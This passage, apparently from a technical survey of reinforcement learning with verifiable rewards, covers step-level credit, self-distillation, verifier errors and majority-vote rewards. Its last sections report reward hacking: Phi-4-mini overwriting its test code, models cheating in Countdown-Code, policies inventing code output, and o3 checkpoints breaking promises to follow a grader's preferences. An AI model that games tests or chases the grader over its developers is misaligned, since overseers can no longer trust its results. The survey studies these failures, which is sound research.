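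3. A judge, gpt-oss-20b, decides which rubric items apply to a response and at which step.
4. Necessary steps and good ideas add to a step's score, and mistakes subtract from it.
5. For each step number, the trainer subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation.
6. Each token gets its step's normalised score plus the response's ordinary GRPO advantage.

One training problem gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and asks for xy + 1/(xy). Multiplying the equations gives xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, so the answer is 10. The rubric includes a warning against forgetting the constant term, 2. Suppose six of eight responses expand the product correctly in step 2, and the other two forget the constant term. Four of the six correct expansions lead to 10, and the other two are followed by a later mistake.

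| Response | GRPO advantage | Normalised score, step 2 | Total advantage, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (four) | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| Correct step 2, wrong answer (two) | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.42 |
| Forgets the 2, wrong answer (two) | −1.00 | −1.73 | −2.73 |

The sound step in a failed response still gets a negative advantage, but a much smaller one than the mistaken step does. The comparison works well here because all eight responses expand the product in step 2. If one response expanded it in step 3, the trainer would compare that step with whatever the others did in step 3.

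The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| DAPO | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| One rubric score per response | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SRaR | 72.5% | 75.8% |

The gain over a single rubric score is the fairest measure of how much step-level credit helps, since the other two baselines did not use GPT-5's rubrics. On the 2025 AIME, SRaR also cut the share of responses that kept repeating or revising themselves from 48.1% to 26.5%.

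Normalising the step scores was essential because without it, the policy learned to write everything as one step, and the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 56.8%. Keeping the rubric out of the outcome reward's mean and standard deviation mattered much less, since including it lowered accuracy by only half a point. Xie and colleagues argue that this separation stops the policy from gaining by gaming the rubric, but a policy that fools the judge still benefits, because the step score goes directly into the advantage and can be as large as the GRPO advantage.

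The judge agreed with human annotators 89% of the time on whether an item applied and 81% of the time on the step. Using a much smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, still gave 71.0% accuracy, so the method tolerates some errors.

### Checking sub-answers before judging steps

*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check intermediate progress on hard problems, and a judge only for responses that are already correct.

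In the first stage, before reinforcement learning starts, a teacher model breaks each problem into sub-questions with checkable answers. If fewer than half of the policy's eight responses to the original problem are correct, the policy tries again with the sub-questions in the prompt but not their answers. Half of the reward is for sub-answers and half for the final answer, but a response earns no credit for anything after its first wrong sub-answer, even a correct final answer. With four sub-questions, a response that answers the first two correctly and gets the third wrong earns 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25.

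The second stage returns to the original problems. Wrong responses earn zero. For correct ones, a judge labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error, and the reward is

u · Π(1 − λⱼfⱼ) · 1/(1 + α ln(N + 1))

where u is the share of useful steps, fⱼ is the share with each of the other four labels, λⱼ sets the penalty for that label, N is the number of steps and α controls the pressure to be brief.

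Liu, Xu and their co-authors trained Qwen3-8B on 2,400 problems from each of two datasets. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks and average response length in tokens.

| Training | DAPO-Math accuracy | DAPO-Math length | Big-Math accuracy | Big-Math length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 55.8% | 6,936 | 53.6% | 8,228 |
| First stage | 65.9% | 6,948 | 62.4% | 6,245 |
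| Both stages | 66.4% | 5,815 | 64.8% | 5,994 |

Most of the accuracy gain came from the program-checked first stage. This stage had the same budget of optimiser updates as the baseline, but it also generated a second set of responses to every hard problem and had a teacher's help. Using sub-questions on every problem gave only 58.5% accuracy on DAPO-Math, so reserving them for problems the policy usually failed was important.

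The second stage mainly made responses shorter and more direct, but it also somewhat reduced coverage. Given 128 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, the model solved 28 after the first stage and 25 after the second, compared with 26 after outcome training.

Both stages sum the step information into one number per response, so neither gives GRPO information about which tokens to change. As in the small-model comparison, the benefit comes from distinguishing better between responses.

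### Restarting from a criticised step

Zhang and colleagues developed STRIDE to address the limited information in scalar rewards by using criticism in words to produce new attempts. A second model, the critic, comments on each step of a failed response and identifies the first error. The policy then restarts from that step with the criticism in view, and also from every earlier step, in case the reasoning went wrong before the first visible error. STRIDE still rewards only correct final answers, which GRPO uses to compare the new attempts.

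The critic needs no step labels either, because it earns its reward by predicting whether the whole response is correct. In GPT-5's grading, the critic located errors correctly 8% of the time early in training and 68% at the end.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, STRIDE averaged 51.1% on five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO averaged 37.0%, and TANGO, which also trains a critic but turns its comments into numerical step rewards, averaged 46.1%. The averages were much closer with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at 36.0% for STRIDE, 32.3% for GRPO and 33.5% for TANGO. The next table breaks down the Qwen result on MATH-500.

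| Where the policy restarts | Criticism in words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No restarts | No | 74.6% |
| First error only | No | 74.8% |
| First error only | Yes | 78.5% |
| Every step up to the first error | No | 79.1% |
| Every step up to the first error | Yes | 84.6% |
| Same, plus numerical step rewards | Yes | 82.6% |

Restarting from several points helped about as much as the criticism did, and the two together helped most. Adding numerical step rewards lowered accuracy by two points, probably because the critic's scores did not always match the final result.

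Bad criticism does no harm if all the new attempts fail, because every advantage is then zero. Zhang and colleagues say this is what happens when the criticism is bad. But if some attempts succeed despite misleading advice, GRPO still updates the policy on a prompt that contains the advice.

### Learning from an error message

A failed program often produces an error message that identifies the line and the input that caused the crash. Hübotter and colleagues use this text directly in Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The version without error messages, described earlier, shows the model a successful response and has it rescore a failed one. With richer feedback, the procedure is as follows.

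1. The policy writes a program, and the trainer runs the tests.
2. The trainer adds the error message to the question, along with a successful response from the same group if there is one.
3. With this text in view, the same model rescores every token of the original program. It does not write a new one.
4. Training moves the policy's ordinary predictions, made without the feedback, towards the rescored ones.

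The model with the feedback in view acts as the teacher. Write x for the question, f for the feedback, hₜ for the tokens before position t, π for the policy and π̄ for the teacher, which the update treats as fixed. The loss is

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, hₜ) ‖ π̄(· | x, f, hₜ) )

Minimising it gives every possible next token v the advantage

log π̄(v | x, f, hₜ) − log π(v | x, hₜ)

For example, suppose the task is to average a list of numbers. The policy's program immediately returns the sum divided by the length, and it crashes on an empty list with a division-by-zero error. The probabilities for the first word of the function's body might change like this:

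| Next token | Without the error message | With the error message | SDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "return" | 90% | 35% | −0.94 |
| "if" | 5% | 60% | +2.48 |
| Anything else | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The update favours starting with a check for an empty list. Tokens that the error message does not affect, such as the function's name, get an advantage near zero. GRPO would not favour "if", because the policy never wrote it.

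#### Results against GRPO

On 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many responses. The researchers trained both models on the evaluation problems, and half of the final tests also supplied feedback during training. The comparison with GRPO is still fair, but it doesn't show how well either model would do on new problems.

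After 60 steps, accuracy was 39.9% with only the test output as feedback, 42.6% with only a successful response, and 48.3% with both. SDPO still beat GRPO when its advantages were averaged over each response, so that all the response's tokens got the same value. The feedback therefore helps even without token-level advantages, though using them worked better.

The teacher also has to change slowly. When the teacher was always the latest policy, training eventually diverged and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. A slowly updated copy of the policy reached about 50%, and a teacher frozen at the start of training reached 48.8%.

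Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn before the model first solves a problem. Hübotter and colleagues trained the model separately on each of nine problems that it almost never solved. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. At the start, the teacher could hardly solve any of these problems, but it could still identify some faulty tokens, and many small corrections eventually led to a solution.

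### Does the signal reward the right tokens?

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, object that SDPO can reward habits that have little to do with the question. Assume that the predictions with and without feedback belong to one joint probability distribution P. Bayes' rule then turns the advantage of a token v into

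log P(f | x, hₜ, v) − log P(f | x, hₜ)

which measures how much the token makes the feedback more predictable. A stock opening such as "To solve this problem efficiently" may do that as well as the choice of algorithm does. In one of their examples, import statements and filler phrases got about as much reward as the words that mattered.

A correction called CREDIT pairs the same response and feedback with an unrelated question from the batch. If the teacher still assigns a token high probability, the token probably isn't specific to the original question. CREDIT takes the token's log-probability under the unrelated question and subtracts a tenth of it from the token's advantage. This adds about 1% to training time.

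Across four science subjects and tool use, CREDIT averaged 67.0% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 66.0% for SDPO and 58.4% for GRPO. On OLMo-3-7B, the averages were 68.2%, 63.8% and 54.6%. Most of the OLMo gain over SDPO came from biology and tool use, where SDPO had been weakest. Most gains on individual tasks were smaller than the margins of error, so the evidence for the objection is stronger than the evidence for this fix. Subtracting half of the log-probability worked less well than subtracting a tenth, because it also weakened the useful part of the signal.

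### Copying a better teacher can lower the reward

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) raise a different objection in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*. They prove that a small SDPO step towards the teacher can make the policy worse, even if the feedback makes the teacher better on average. Their proof uses three possible responses, one excellent, one mediocre and one bad. The numbers below illustrate the effect.

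| Response | Reward | Policy | Teacher | SDPO's loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 50% | +0.20 | +0.45 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 75% | 5% | −0.72 | −0.70 |
| Bad | 0 | 20% | 45% | +0.51 | +0.25 |
| Average reward | – | 0.425 | 0.525 | −0.16 | +0.10 |

The last two columns show how fast each probability changes at the start of a natural-gradient step, an idealised update that accounts for how parameters affect probabilities. SDPO's loss correctly moves probability away from the mediocre response, but it moves most of that probability to the bad one.

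Their alternative, DistIL, minimises the cross-entropy

−Σ_v π̄(v | x, f, hₜ) · log π(v | x, hₜ)

which moves each probability straight towards the teacher's. A small step therefore raises the average reward if the teacher's average is higher and the policy can represent the change. If the teacher in the table stayed fixed, both losses would eventually lead to it, so the objection concerns the path. The path matters in training because the teacher keeps changing along with the policy.

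SDPO adjusts each token by comparing the model's predictions with the teacher's at that position only, so it may not penalize a token that causes problems later in the response. DistIL also adds a term that discourages tokens followed by large disagreement with the teacher. The method builds on DAgger, an older algorithm in which a learner acts for itself and an expert advises it in the situations it reaches.

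| Task and model | GRPO | SDPO | DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| Science, OLMo-3-7B | 62.7% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B | 40.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% |

Agrawal and colleagues also used reference solutions as feedback to train models on 738 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 512 attempts. GRPO left accuracy unchanged because it had no successes to learn from. On the 2025 AIME, DistIL beat the next-best method by 3.8 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.4 points with Qwen3-8B.

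### When a scalar reward is still needed

Self-distillation depends on how well the model can diagnose its own mistakes. SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B and only slightly better on the smallest Qwen3 models. A mixture with 90% of the weight on GRPO's advantage clearly beat SDPO alone on Qwen3-0.6B but did slightly worse than SDPO on Qwen3-8B. A scalar reward is therefore most useful for weak models and for tasks with vague or misleading feedback.

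Stronger models still need the verifier to identify successful responses, and those responses contributed much of SDPO's gain in programming. They also need it to check that training is working, because a model can agree with its teacher and still be wrong. In one experiment with CREDIT, Shen and colleagues gave the teacher the model's own reasoning but no successful solution. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose to 57.1% within 35 training steps and then fell to 26.7%.

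## Wrong marks and rewards that can be gamed

A verifier can err by marking a correct answer wrong (a false negative) or a wrong answer correct (a false positive).

Programs that check mathematical answers mostly produce false negatives, because they reject correct answers in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that in the audit behind *TinyV* (2025), 38.5% of the 226,000 responses a checker had rejected were correct. Software tests mostly produce false positives, because they don't cover every case. Both patterns have exceptions. For example, *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a mathematics checker that accepts any answer off by one if the reference answer is 10,000 or more, which is consistent with a relative tolerance of 0.01%.

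### Random errors

Suppose the verifier passes a wrong response with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, whatever the response contains. If the policy's true success probability is p, the trainer observes a success rate of

q = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

With mean subtraction, the average update is the gradient of this observed rate. Because a and b are constants,

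∇q = (1 − a − b) ∇p

Random errors therefore shrink the average update but keep its direction as long as a + b is below 1. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the update is 70% of the size it would have without errors. If a + b = 1, wrong responses pass as often as correct ones, and the average update is zero. If a + b is above 1, training makes the policy worse. The errors may leave the average mark unchanged. With a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and a true success rate of p = 1/3, the observed success rate is also 1/3.

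GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the observed marks, so in large groups a question's weight becomes (1 − a − b)/√(q(1 − q)). *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same factor. The table shows the weight at three success probabilities.

| Errors | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 10% false positives | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
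| 10% false negatives | 4.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

False positives do most damage on hard questions, where they can outnumber real successes, and false negatives do most damage on easy ones.

GRPO's normalisation does not fully cancel the shrinkage in the signal when a = b, although Hou argues that it does. It would if the errors multiplied every reward in a group by the same factor, but they flip individual marks, so the standard deviation does not shrink along with the signal. At a true success rate of 20%, flipping 10% of the marks cuts GRPO's average update by 27%, and flipping 30% cuts it by 67%. An optimiser such as Adam can compensate for a reduction common to all questions, but the update remains noisier relative to its size.

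If a trainer knows the rate a at which wrong answers are marked right and the rate b at which right answers are marked wrong, they can replace each mark r with (r − a)/(1 − a − b), which equals the true mark on average. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction, so it has to be applied after normalisation. With real verifiers, Gupta and Joshi report that corrections of this kind gain 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary rule-based reward.

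### What random errors cost in practice

Hou tested wrong marks on GSM8K with the 1-billion-parameter model and three-example prompt described earlier. One reward flipped 10% of the marks in both directions, and another checked only the format. Each run lasted 80 steps, and an accurate verifier graded the final tests.

| Training reward | Accuracy on 1,319 test questions |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.3% |
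| Accurate marks | 44.4% |
| 10% of marks flipped, two runs | 42.1% and 45.9% |
| Format only, two runs | 26.0% and 22.5% |

Flipping 10% of the marks did no measurable harm. With 30% flipped, two runs kept 61% and 83% of the gain from accurate marks, measured after 60 steps on a separate set of questions. The same error rates did far more harm when Hou used the verifier to pick one of 32 responses from the untrained model. Accuracy fell from 77.2% with accurate marks to 53.1% with 10% flipped and 28.7% with 30% flipped. A single false positive can make the verifier pick a wrong response, but its effect on training is averaged over thousands of marks.

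The format-only runs also show how easily a trainer can miss a bad reward. When Hou's evaluation mistakenly reused the training reward, accuracy appeared near-perfect throughout.

Hou used a single error rate for both false positives and false negatives. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the two rates separately on GSM8K, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. False negatives reduced accuracy faster than false positives did. Sampling more responses per question brought quickly diminishing returns and did not close the gap to training with accurate marks.

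Rad and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry in a larger experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 programming problems for 1,410 steps, using groups of eight, and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems.

| False-positive rate a | False-negative rate b | 1 − a − b | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
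| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results change direction where the formula predicts, at a + b = 1. The weights above may explain why the two studies disagree about which error is worse. Rad and colleagues' policy failed most of its problems, so false positives should have done more harm. Qwen2.5 models solve much more of GSM8K, so false negatives matter more there. The weights can't be the whole explanation, however. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks after GRPO with accurate marks, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives.

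False negatives do more harm in GRPO than in methods that only filter training data. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a model trained on its own passing programs did just as well when the verifier wrongly rejected three quarters of the correct ones, because those programs were left out of the training data. Under GRPO, a rejected correct program gets a negative advantage. When the verifier rejected a quarter of correct programs, the policy's true success rate on its own training responses was 60.8%, compared with 69.6% with accurate marks.

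Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast a model learns but not the performance it eventually reaches, provided a + b is below 1 and there is no KL penalty. Their runs were too short to confirm this. Mitsuhashi and colleagues' results don't refute this conclusion either, because they added responses per question, which makes the average update less noisy but no larger. Models also differ in how much error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped all the marks on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors, but that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%.

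Completely random rewards, for which a + b = 1, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true marks. This seems to contradict the formula. Gupta and Joshi note that the gains largely vanished on the newer 2025 AIME and did not carry over to Llama or OLMo2 models. When given 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, so it had probably seen many of the problems before. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but improvement on an old benchmark is poor evidence that a reward is informative.

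### Errors the policy can learn to produce

Suppose all eight responses in a group are wrong and one passes by mistake. GRPO gives that response an advantage of +2.65, the same as if the policy had solved a hard question for the first time. Random errors fall on different kinds of wrong responses, so their effects cancel on average. But if the verifier always passes responses with a certain feature, each such update reinforces that feature.

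To see the difference in the gradient, let h be the probability that the policy gives a wrong response that passes. Without false negatives, q = p + h, so

∇q = ∇p + ∇h

For random errors, h = a(1 − p), so the policy can raise h only by getting more answers wrong, which lowers q. For systematic errors, ∇h can point towards something else, such as using a particular phrase. If 3% of responses contain that phrase and 1% are correct, the phrase also gets more reinforcement at first.

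Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums of several decimal numbers. With accurate marks, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B improved from about 20% to 90%. The researchers then made the verifier accept any response that contained a chosen word. With "Certainly", the policy learned to begin with that word but still did mostly correct arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off below the level reached with accurate marks. With "python", it learned to write code it could not run and to invent the output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Gupta and Joshi give final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for accurate marks.

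The outcome depended on how often the feature appeared before training and on its conditional advantage, the average true advantage of responses that contain it. Common features caused collapse when they were associated with wrong answers and a plateau when they were associated with correct ones. Rare features associated with wrong answers usually disappeared.

The verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how training will go. When Egashira and colleagues accepted answers within a fixed relative error, nearly every wrong answer was passing by about step 50, and learning stalled. Accepting errors on only one side of the true answer halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but results were worse because it pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

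Systematic false negatives were less harmful because the policy could learn to avoid them. A verifier that rejected every correct answer in English delayed training but didn't stop it. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. But if the verifier rejects every answer to a class of questions, the policy can't learn from those questions.

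Using an accurate verifier on every tenth step mostly fixed the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using one on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the rewarded feature and combined it with correct reasoning.

Flawed verifiers don't always cause so much trouble. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with software tests that had natural gaps. The share of false positives did not grow, and accuracy on new problems was about the same as with stricter tests. This was true even though nearly half of the wrongly awarded reward went to programs with real bugs. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) offers a possible reason. When questions share parameters, reinforcing a wrong answer on one question makes the same error more likely on others. The error becomes more common if the verifiers for those questions also accept it, but if they reject it, the updates from those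 questions make it less likely again.

### Using the majority answer as the reference

When a question has no reference answer, a trainer can treat the most common answer in the group as correct. Every response that gives this answer earns 1 and the rest earn 0.

On the cube question, six of the eight responses answered 84 and two gave the correct answer, 72. The majority reward would give each wrong response an advantage of +0.58 and each correct one −1.73. True marks would give advantages of the same size with opposite signs.

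A wrong majority often does less damage than this. Suppose that, of eight responses, two share a wrong answer, one is correct, and five give different wrong answers. The majority reward marks the first three incorrectly but still correctly rejects the other five. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the individual marks were correct. Training on such marks raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%, though this model may have seen those problems before too.

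Errors compound over longer runs, because reinforcing a wrong majority answer makes it more common, and the next group is then even more likely to agree on it. Gupta and Joshi report a run in which the accuracy of the marks fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), which used small models and an artificial task, the majority reward reached 0.999 as accuracy on new questions fell from 82% to 50%.

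In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang and colleagues show that wrong majority answers cause the collapse. Three Qwen3 models first improved at mathematics and then quickly got worse, but training became stable when the researchers removed the questions whose majority answer was wrong.

A trainer without reference answers can't identify those questions, but may be able to pay for a few true labels. Wang and colleagues choose them by how much a label would change the update. Their Corrective Advantage Gap is the distance between a group's advantages under the true answer and under the majority answer:

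gap = √( Σ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)² )

where Aᵢ uses the true answer and Ãᵢ the majority answer. For the cube question, the gap is 5.66, the largest possible for eight responses. If no response is correct and the answers vary, the gap is 2.83, because the true label would only cancel a harmful update. If the majority is right, the gap is zero and the label is wasted.

Computing the gap requires the label, so the researchers train two small classifiers on the labels they have already bought. One estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the other predicts the gap where it probably isn't. The researchers then keep the majority answers judged reliable, buy labels for questions with a large predicted gap, and drop the rest.

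With labels for only 20% of the questions, this method consistently beat majority rewards on mathematics and logic, and its results were much closer to those of training with every label. It was essential to choose the right questions to label. In a preliminary test with a similarly limited number of labels, training still collapsed when the questions were chosen at random, and improved most when they were chosen by the true gap.

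### Gaming the tests

False positives become more dangerous when the policy can tamper with the verifier, because it can then pass tests without solving anything. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Wu and Tang (2026) in which Phi-4-mini could overwrite the code that evaluated its programs. Its first attempts to do this failed and it went back to solving problems, but it later found a way that worked. By the end, 99.9% of its responses were hacks, and it solved only 1.2% of the problems.

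In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) also gave policies access to the tests. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating, before applying reinforcement learning. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. A small share of bad examples can therefore be enough to teach a policy a hack that reinforcement learning then amplifies.

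Even when the test files are protected, a model can game tests that check the wrong thing. Helff and colleagues (2026) trained models to find a general rule that sorts examples into classes. The verifier checked only whether the classes were right, so the models learned to list the class of each example instead of finding a rule. Models can also exploit a judge's errors or partial credit for the form of an answer, as in Yang's physics experiment.

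Closing a specific loophole often works well. In the logic task, a stricter verifier that checked for a real rule kept the reward close to true performance. In a separate test of tool-using agents, better-protected graders cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. Wu and Tang instead looked for a pattern of internal activity associated with shortcuts and lowered the advantage of responses that showed it. The hack rate fell, but only to 24.9%, and the share of solved problems rose to 12.0%.

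### When models follow the grader's preferences

Training can also make a model more responsive to what it believes a grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developers' intentions.

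The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs.

1. They took a checkpoint, a saved version of a model from one point in training, and made two copies.
2. They fine-tuned one copy on synthetic documents stating that the grader rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.
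4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

They used checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward task completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding evaluations, where the documents described harmless preferences, such as one kind of loop over another. Later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two parties other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that later checkpoints were more sensitive to graders in particular, not just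 more easily influenced by documents.

These were intermediate versions of o3, not the released model, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The method shows that beliefs about the grader affect behaviour, but not whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The researchers did not compare different rewards, so the o3 results can't show whether binary rewards, graded rewards or verifier errors caused the change.

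A more accurate verifier would not necessarily prevent reward-seeking. If every mark matches the developers' intentions, a reward-seeking policy earns as much as one that follows those intentions, so the reward doesn't favour the policy that follows them. If some marks are wrong, the reward-seeking policy can earn more. Højmark and colleagues' tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, are consistent with this concern. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points, but by 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.
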